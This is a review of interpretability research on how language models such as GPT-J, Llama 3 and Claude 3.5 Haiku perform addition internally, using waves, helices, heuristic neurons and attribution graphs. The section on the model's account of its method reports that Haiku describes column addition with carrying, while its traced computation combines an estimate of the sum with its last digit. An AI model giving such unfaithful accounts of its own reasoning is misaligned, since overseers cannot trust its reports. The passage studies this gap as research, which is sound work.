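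Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a classifier to read a remainder from an embedding, because other variation can hide the wave. Suppose an embedding places each number on a line at the sum of its last digit and its remaining digits, so that 13 is at 3 + 1 = 4. The last digit contributes a clear wave of period 10, but 13 and 4 share the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart.

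Their result limits the comparison with training from scratch, because it shows that pre-training is not the only way to get useful waves. Fu and colleagues found that training from scratch can produce circular number representations when sums span several tokens, because the model then has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000. When every number fits in one token, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the outcome depends on the rule for updating the weights. These findings do not undermine the filtering experiment on GPT-2-XL, which tested what the waves do.

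### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. Each model has between six and eight billion weights. Of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They proposed that the models represent a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and sine at each of four periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. In symbols,

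h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where h(a) is the model's internal state at the number's token and C is a table of fitted weights. With one circle, the points would climb a spiral staircase as a increases, going round while the linear term rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

For 36 + 59, the angles on the period-10 circle are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

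If a model scored answers by adding the four waves with equal weights, the correct answer, 95, would score 4. So would 195, so the model could not distinguish the two using the circles alone. The neighbouring numbers 94 and 96 would score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the period-100 circle. This may be why GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by ten. Of its incorrect numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failed carries were the cause.

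To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in a sum and replaced the model's state at that number's token with the helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the complete original state. Using nine principal components instead raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

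This is strong evidence that the helix carries most of the information GPT-J needs about each number in an addition problem. The helix does not capture all the information about numbers in the model, because it did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

### From two helices to one in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the rest of the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27:

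1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert that helix into scores for possible answers.

The model relies on a few components for most of this computation. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching all 28. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when about 1% of its neurons were left intact and the rest were held at their averages. The total input to each of those intact neurons rose and fell as waves in a, b and a + b. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

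They conclude that all three models use a form of the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of two points on a circle. Their evidence supports the beginning and end of this process better than the middle. They show that the last token holds a helix for a + b. They could not isolate how the MLPs build it, but they suspect that the MLPs use the angle-sum identities. But the Pizza algorithm also takes two points on a circle and ends with the point for their sum. So the final helix shows that GPT-J computes the sum as angles, but not that it multiplies waves as the original Clock does.

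The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where a helix for a + b accounted for less of the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses modified algorithms, and suggest that its gated MLPs may be the reason. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two weighted sums of the same state, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. Gated MLPs could equally bring Llama closer to the original Clock, which requires a multiplication that ordinary neurons have to approximate.

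Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why the model uses circles. The numbers in GPT-J also lie almost perfectly along a line (R² = 0.997), but when the researchers added numbers by their positions on that line, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 came out right, because a small error in position is enough to reach a neighbouring number. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on a circle with a short period.

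### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and added the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, the release before Llama 3.1. Their prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The researchers used patching to find a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. They then replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured the logit of the right answer. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with all its activations averaged and 1 is the intact model. It needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and late MLP layers. About 45% of the neurons that were important for each operation were important only for that operation.

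Many of these neurons responded to patterns that a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and its output weights raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to one operand, for example when it was even or fell within a certain range, and often passed information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these rules a heuristic. Many heuristics each raise the score of 158 a little, and no single one determines the answer.

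A program compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that a given rule should cover, and assigned the neuron to the rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. It classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The researchers defined the rules after looking at plots, and they acknowledge that other categories might describe the neurons better.

The researchers tested each heuristic by switching off all the neurons tied to it. On prompts to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they removed neurons separately for each prompt, choosing only those tied to heuristics that its operands and answer satisfied. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons tied to other heuristics. In Pythia, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought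 accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

These results show that the labels predict which neurons matter for which sums. Nikankin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. On their project page, they say another, algorithm-based mechanism is "unlikely" to exist. They accept that models use Fourier features, but consider these features only part of the mechanism.

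### Why the two descriptions can both be right

The two studies' lists of models overlap, but Nikankin and colleagues did their most detailed work on Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 1,000, while Kantamneni and Tegmark did theirs on GPT-J, with operands below 100. Some of the disagreement may come from the difference in models and sums.

More importantly, finding neurons with simple roles cannot rule out an algorithm. The small networks that add with waves also consist of such neurons, each responding to certain inputs and favouring certain answers, so someone who looked at each neuron separately could describe the network as a bag of heuristics. One has to compare the neurons' frequencies and phases to see the formula that connects them.

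Many of the heuristics can also be described in terms of waves. A neuron that responds to even numbers can use the period-2 wave, and one that responds to numbers ending in 6 can combine the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can use a long-period wave or the linear term.

Some heuristic neurons may not take part in adding. If Llama works like GPT-J, the last token already holds the sum by the middle layers, and later neurons only convert it into an output token. A neuron in layer 24 that responds to a range of results could be doing this conversion. In GPT-J, 84% of the neurons with the largest direct effect on the answer came after layer 18, where the helix for the sum was already in place.

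The heuristics are still needed alongside the helix. The helix describes what the neurons read and write as a group, but not which neuron handles which numbers or why the model fails on particular sums. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

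### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that a model stores a number as separate digits, each represented on a circle. They began by examining errors in addition. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

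They then trained probes, small models that read one piece of information from a network's internal state. Each probe mapped the state to a point on a circle, and the point's angle gave the value of one digit. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Base 5 came next, at 67% and 72%, and every other base they report was at 16% or less. A single circle for all 2,000 numbers almost never gave the exact value. Mistral splits numbers into one token per digit, but Llama has a separate token for each number up to 999, so the Llama result is not a by-product of its tokens.

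To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change that digit by 5. Rotating the tens circle, for example, should give 325. The output was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in 47% to 50%. A comparable edit along a line gave the exact result in less than 1% of cases. The circles influence the answer, but the low rate of exact results suggests that the model also represents the number in another form, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

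For the last digit, their circle is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. The accounts could differ on the tens digit. A tens-digit circle puts 39 at the same point as 30, 36 degrees from 40, while a period-100 circle puts 39 and 40 only 3.6 degrees apart.

The probes cannot easily distinguish these arrangements. If a model has only a smooth period-100 circle, a probe can turn it back by 4.5 places, so that 39 becomes 3.45 tens and 40 becomes 3.55. Rounding then gives the correct digits, 3 and 4, and the same turn works for every other number. The half-turn experiment cannot easily distinguish them either, because half a turn of a period-100 circle also takes 375 to 325. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a kind of helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The digit account is therefore best read as evidence that base 10 organises the model's numbers, but not yet that the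 model uses separate digits instead of waves.

### Where Llama 3 writes the sum

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, looked for the layer at which a three-digit sum stops depending on the tokens that posed the question. Yan copied states from one addition prompt into another in Llama 3 8B. Up to layer 16, copying the states of every token except the last transferred the first prompt's answer about 99% of the time, while copying the last token's state never did. From layer 17 onwards, only copying the last token's state transferred the answer.

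Removing attention from layer 17 onward reduced accuracy to about zero, while removing it from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or more. The attention in layer 17 therefore makes the last essential transfer of information, and MLPs can complete the computation at the last token.

Yan calls this point the result-writing boundary, but the copying experiment does not show that the sum already exists there. Copying the last token would also transfer the answer if the token held both operands and a later MLP added them.

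Yan also edited single digits of the result at the last token. To change 423 into 453, for example, Yan subtracted a direction associated with a 2 in the tens place and added one associated with a 5. This worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions learned with a different hundreds digit failed, but they mostly worked after a rotation fitted to the new context. Random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context did not help.

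The directions that mark the sum of the units digits showed the same dependence. Their average similarity between contexts with different tens digits fell from 0.94 in layer 17 to 0.41 in layer 28 (1 means identical). After the fitted rotation, the similarity was at least 0.99 throughout.

This makes a simple version of the digit account unlikely for the later layers, because a digit with its own independent circle would have the same directions whatever the other digits were. A helix predicts at least some of the rotation. The step from 42 to 45 points in a different direction from the step from 72 to 75 on the helix's period-100 circle, but the two steps point in the same direction on its period-10 circle, so the helix alone may not explain how large the effect becomes.

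### Neurons that write waves

The most direct evidence that neurons and waves are parts of the same computation comes from Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12 directly, even though months form a cycle of twelve and the model arranges their names in a circle.

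Feucht and colleagues showed this by transferring the internal sum between tasks. Pasting the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Pasting in the other direction made it answer 14, never the name of a month. The model got some months questions wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of these cases, the pasted state still produced the correct sum, which shows that the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

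They also located the addition more precisely than the copying experiment in Llama 3 could, tracing it to the MLP in layer 18. Just before this MLP, they could replace the starting month or the number of months separately at the last token, with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and they could now fully replace the resulting month, so this MLP combines the two inputs.

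Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer, about 0.2% of the total, that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. The neurons fall into clusters by period. Each neuron is active for sums that recur at a particular period, and its output weights write to the circle with that period. A single neuron follows a heuristic like "the sum is even", and together the clusters compute the coordinates of the sum on a set of circles.

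Sums pasted from the months task also raised the probability of answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. This fits the waves that Feucht and colleagues recovered, which had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 and so all have the same value at 14 and at 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds unspecified because sums involving months are always small.

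Researchers could also steer the model on all the tasks with waves learned from plain addition, but only after multiplying their strength by ten. Other information in the model evidently counteracts the change, so the model probably also represents the sum in some other form.

### Where the wave description breaks down

A description that fits Llama may not fit other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found the directions that control the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They then ranked the directions by how closely each matched a Fourier wave. In Llama, the 11 best-matching directions produced about 84% of the full effect on the answer. In Gemma, the top 11 produced 23% and the other 11 about 7%. The full effect appeared only when both sets acted together. Setting the waves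 to a chosen value made that value the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma.

Gemma's number representations show periodic structure, but these waves are not the main means of control. Fu and colleagues found the same gap in embeddings between observing a wave and showing that the model uses it.

Gemma also holds information about digits beyond the one it is about to write. Juan and colleagues separated its controlling directions into 9 that determine the next digit and 13 that the output layer cannot read. They took two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only those 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases. A model that writes an answer digit by digit therefore does not necessarily compute it that way.

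### Observations that would separate the accounts

For Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron and wave accounts largely describe the same computation at different scales. They would conflict if the heuristic neurons did important work that no small set of waves could reproduce. In GPT-J, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of their performance. Doing the same to the 3,200 heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B would test this more directly. If the model stayed accurate, the heuristics would be parts of a wave algorithm, but they would be computing something the waves don't capture if accuracy fell sharply on scattered pairs of operands.

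A different measurement could show whether the middle of the computation resembles a Clock or a Pizza. If the model averages points, as a Pizza does, its period-10 signal for the sum should weaken when the operands differ by 5, as 30 and 35 do, because they are on opposite sides of the circle, though other neurons might compensate. A model that multiplies waves, as a Clock does, should not show this weakness.

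Probe errors near the boundaries between tens could help show whether a model represents numbers as smooth waves or as separate digits. If it uses a smooth period-100 circle, a probe for the tens digit should fail most often on numbers next to a boundary, such as 39 and 40, whereas if it uses a separate circle for each digit, the probe should fail no more often on 39 than on 35. Both accounts predict answers that are off by exactly ten, so those errors, which researchers often cite, cannot show which account is right.

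## Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59

The wave and heuristic accounts came from models whose weights anyone can download. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released the previous October. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described a method for tracing a model's computation and tried it on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of tasks and studied the addition features in other kinds of text. According to both papers, Haiku estimates the size of the sum on one path and finds its last digit on another, then combines the two.

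### A substitute with readable parts

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLP layers using units called features, which are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

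Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ. The activities of the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where E(ℓ) is a table of weights for reading the stream. JumpReLU is a response function that turns every value below a threshold into zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

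where each D is a table of weights for writing. Training reduced the squared difference between this imitation and the real output. It also penalised activity, so most features stay at zero most of the time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on any one token.

The imitation is imperfect, and its errors build up when it replaces every MLP at once. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the version with every MLP replaced predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added back everything the imitation had missed at each layer and token. They also froze the attention patterns, the proportions in which each head copies information from other positions, at Haiku's values. The corrected version produces exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, but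 may compute it through different steps.

### Attribution graphs and operand plots

With attention and the model's scaling steps frozen, the effect of feature s on feature t is the activity of s multiplied by a weight. The total input to t is the sum of these effects, including those from the input tokens and the corrections. In an attribution graph, the features, tokens, corrections and candidate answers are nodes, and the effects are arrows.

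Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning procedure removed about nine-tenths of the nodes but lost about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then grouped features that seemed to do the same job into "supernodes". They did this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

Ameisen and colleagues ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every a and b from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's 10,000 values on a square grid, which they call an operand plot, with a along one side and b along the other. For addition, this is a better way to label a feature than the method researchers usually use, which is to read passages of text that activate the feature and guess what the passages have in common.

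Each role produces a different pattern. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers produces a horizontal or vertical stripe. A feature that responds to the sum produces a diagonal stripe, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" produces a grid of dots, ten apart in each direction. Wide, blurred stripes indicate low precision. The plot shows all of a feature's behaviour on two-digit sums, so researchers don't have to guess it from examples.

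### Three paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 starts with features that separately represent each number's last digit, its exact value and its approximate size. From there, Ameisen and colleagues traced three paths:

- On the low-precision path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
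- A path of intermediate precision between these two helps to narrow down the size of the sum. Lindsey and colleagues leave it out of their shorter account.

The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

An estimate and the last digit determine the sum if the estimate is off by less than 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to an estimate of 92 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry the 1, because the estimate is based on both whole numbers. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division between size and remainders in GPT-2-XL.

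An attribution graph covers only one prompt. To find out whether the model computes other sums the same way, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. These weights measure how strongly one feature responds to what another writes into the residual stream. Most of them are uninformative, because many pairs of features have a large weight between them but are never active together. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

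Most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots. Features for a single number fed features for particular combinations, which fed features for the sum. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The 18-layer model had the same families of features, but they were less precise. It answered 98.6% of the sums correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku. This is good evidence that the arrangement is general, although the fixed weights omit everything that attention moves between positions.

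### Why the model needs a lookup table

The most distinctive part of this account is a set of features for particular combinations of inputs, such as "6 + 9". Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup-table features, because together they work like a memorised addition table for single digits. A short proof shows that going straight from the two numbers to a feature for their sum, which would be a simpler design, is impossible in one step.

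Before it applies its response function, a feature adds up its inputs. If a and b reach it separately, its total input has the form

f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + r,

where p depends only on the first number, q depends only on the second, and r is constant. Suppose a feature is meant to respond whenever the sum is 5. It must then respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) + 2r = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

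If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, the two on the right cannot both be below it. The feature must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 = 4 or 2 + 4 = 6. In general, a feature that responds to x + y and z + w must also respond to x + w or z + y, which Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup-table feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 satisfies the constraint. It responds to 36 + 59 and 46 + 29, and swapping the second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 46 + 59, which also pair a 6 with a 9. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" satisfies the constraint for the same reason. A later feature can respond to all sums ending in 5 by switching on whenever any of the relevant lookup-table features is active. Addition therefore takes at least two steps after the numbers arrive at the equals sign.

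Lindsey and colleagues say the "6 + 9" feature is active for those digits in either order. Under the constraint, a feature that responds to both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless an earlier feature has already combined the two numbers.

The small networks that add with waves have the same limit, because each of their neurons also adds a term that depends on a to a term that depends on b. They get a function of a + b only by combining many neurons.

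The proof assumes that the attention each number receives does not depend on the other number. It also applies to every transcoder feature because of how the transcoder adds up its inputs. It therefore explains why the transcoder needs lookup-table features, but it can't show on its own that Haiku's neurons split up the addition as the features do.

### Interfering with the paths

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing Haiku's internal states while it processed 36 + 59. For each supernode, they set its features to the negative of their original values, which goes further than switching them off. They then recorded the effects on later supernodes and on the answer.

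| Features reversed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 + 9" lookup table | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing either last-digit feature suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the features for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5. The features for sums near 92 were mostly unaffected. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate size suppressed the estimate but not the last-digit path. The two paths are largely independent, as expected from the graph.

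The particular answers are harder to explain. If the model loses the 6 and adds 9 to itself, the last digit should be 8, which fits the answer of 98. Losing the 9 should then mean adding 6 to itself, which gives 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the arithmetic of these results. The model does not normally produce negative activity, so its response may not follow a simple rule.

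The answer 98 also shows that "near 92" is only a rough label. The closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, so a model that relied on an estimate of exactly 92 would have answered 88. Either the estimate is centred above 92 or, as Ameisen and colleagues propose, other signals about size keep the answer in the 90s.

The clearest quantitative support comes from reversing the lookup-table feature. Without a usable last digit, the model's remaining signals narrowed the answer to a range of about 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so a last digit is enough to identify the sum within that range.

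The experiments used the same frozen attention patterns as the graph, so a feature's direct effect on the next one was almost guaranteed to be close to the calculated value. Effects further along the path and on the answer are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the output the most important evidence. They chose the range of layers where each intervention had the most effect, so the results are better evidence of what each path contributes than of how much it contributes in normal use.

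### Journal dates, tables and brackets

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 + 9" feature was also active in text with no addition problems. In many of these passages, the next number could be expected to end in 5. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and the model was about to predict its end at minute 45. It was also active in a financial table in which costs rose by about $9,000 a row, from $26,880 in one row to $35,820 in the next. In thousands, that is roughly 26 + 9 = 35.

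The feature often appeared in academic citations. One cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960 with one volume a year, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The last two digits of each number give 59 + 36 = 95, the same sum as in the original prompt.

The attribution graph for this citation contained five features from the ordinary arithmetic graphs. It also contained two groups of features for the year the journal began, one for years around 1960 and another for years ending in 0. These groups seem to supply the approximate size and exact last digit that the addition paths use.

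Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that the lookup table contributes to the prediction by replacing the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, which changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the answers of 98 and 91, because the model uses the inserted features in other sums and the last digit changed to 8, as 9 + 9 requires. Suppressing the "6 + 9" features had little direct effect on the year but changed the prediction through the features for the sum.

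Haiku can also use a lookup-table result as a step in a longer calculation. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 had two opposing effects. By default, they raised the score of the answer 9. When other features indicated that the expression had a further step, the same features also activated a circuit that used the 9 as an intermediate result. The evidence for this example comes mainly from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues call it only suggestive of a general strategy.

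Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B likewise reuses its addition neurons for months, weekdays and hours. In both models, the shared parts add only after something else has determined that addition is needed and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how Haiku determines this for journals, measurements or costs.

### The model's account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it replied "95". When they asked it to explain briefly how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

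This is the column method taught in schools. The researchers made a new attribution graph for the answer "95" to check whether the longer conversation had led Haiku to use that method. They found the same features for inputs, lookup tables and sums as before.

Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to find the last digit. But the graph has no step that adds a carried 1 to the 3 and the 5, and the explanation omits the graph's estimate of the whole sum. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation and the computation differ because the model learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the column method. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right, which didn't require its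 method to match its explanation.

The interventions fit the graph somewhat better than they fit the explanation. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones digits could easily have turned the 9 into an 8, but both altered answers, 98 and 91, stayed in the 90s. This is only mild evidence, since 9 + 9 would also produce a carry.

The comparison also covers only one question, and the graph captures only part of the computation, so a carrying step could exist in the part it misses. Haiku gave its explanation after answering, so the comparison doesn't cover cases where a model writes out column addition first. In those cases, each digit the model writes becomes part of its input and can affect the answer.

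### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7% across many kinds of text, measured as squared error relative to the size of the MLP outputs. The error on sums may be higher or lower, so this figure does not measure how much of the addition mechanism is missing. The corrections for the transcoder's error have no readable meaning, so the graph can show that they contribute to an answer but not why.

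Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. They switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the predicted effects. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predictions put the effects in exactly the right order. In the 18-layer model, predictions were reasonably good one layer after a disturbance but much worse after many layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for short sections of the path from input to answer than for the whole path.

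Frozen attention is a more specific problem for addition. In the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, attention helped to multiply waves because the amount of attention varied with the inputs. An attribution graph records that amount as a fixed number. If Haiku's attention multiplies waves in the same way, the multiplication would look like ordinary copying in the graph. The interventions also kept attention frozen, so they could not have revealed it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain how attention patterns form, and say that they chose examples in which attention was not central. They did not test that assumption for addition.

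Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Addition is one of the better-supported successes, because the operand plots, the fixed weights and the interventions all show the same main division between approximate size and last digit.

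### Labels and groups

The simplified diagram of three paths also depends on how people label and group the features. Ameisen and colleagues report making many mistakes when they labelled addition features from text examples alone. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5, because the number that followed in the examples ended in 5. They also had trouble telling apart low-precision features of different scales. They corrected these mistakes using the operand plots, but no such plots exist for most of what a language model does.

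Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested whether a language model could do the grouping in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They made graphs for about 200 addition prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They then had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from text examples and sort the descriptions into groups. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% of the names described tokens in the prompt, such as a plus sign or a particular digit, and 29% described a general tendency to output numbers.

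The groups nevertheless did well on standard tests of interpretability. When a language model picked which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything important about the computation.

The result doesn't show that Gemma lacks the two paths, because the procedure had no operand plots and ignored the connections between features, which were the most important evidence for Haiku. It does show that the paths are not apparent from the features alone. Researchers found them in Haiku by examining all 10,000 sums and grouping the features with a specific question in mind.

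### Other ways to divide the computation

Even if every label is correct, the features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that their account is compatible with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in open models. The last-digit path would correspond to short-period waves, and the estimate to long-period waves and the linear term. Ameisen and colleagues add that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be by-products of an underlying wave representation.

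Other features don't fit the wave account. Haiku has a feature that promotes numbers starting with 9 and another that mainly promotes numbers starting with 95. Between 0 and 999, the numbers that start with 9 are 9, 90 to 99, and 900 to 999. These groups have different widths and uneven gaps, so a few waves could not represent them accurately. Another feature promotes small numbers and round ones. Haiku therefore seems to represent how people write and use numbers, as well as the numbers' size and remainders.

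The transcoder could also make a computation look more like a lookup table than it is. Its training penalises activity, which may favour narrow features that are inactive on most inputs. One way to test for this is to apply the method to a task researchers already understand. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in this model lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

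The transcoder had relevant features, including several that promoted large numbers, but the result was less tidy than the original circuit. The most influential feature mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers. One influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire notes that some of these features resemble the addition features in Haiku.

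This makes it plausible that a transcoder can break a smooth computation into separate cases. One weakness of the test is that the researchers selected features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Selecting features across many starting years might have given a cleaner circuit. The parallelogram constraint also gives an independent reason to expect lookup-table features for addition, because it rules out a direct route to the sum, but no similar argument requires a special feature for the year 11.

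A more direct check is to trace circuits without a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which need no corrections because they are part of the model itself. They argue that neurons can give circuits as compact as those from learned features. They compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, an older type of substitute, on a grammar task. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much harder to interpret than transcoder features, but they used different methods and tasks.

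For addition, Arora and colleagues ran the same kind of test over 10,000 sums, measuring how well each neuron's contribution to the answer separated sums with a given property from other sums. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a score close to 0 means the neuron consistently opposes answers with that property.

Many neurons separated sums by their last digit, and their operand plots were clean. As a control, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to the sum's remainder when divided by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron that distinguished odd sums from even ones and one, in the final layer, that responded to whether the sum was divisible by 5. Scores for 3, 7 and 9, which have no factor in common with 10, stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last-digit patterns were unlikely to be due to chance.

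This result supports the last-digit path in a model from another company, without using a substitute model that might have created the path. It is better evidence for the features that represent the sum than for the lookup tables that feed them, because the search was for properties of the sum. It doesn't cover a newer generation of models, since Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both date from 2024, as Haiku does.

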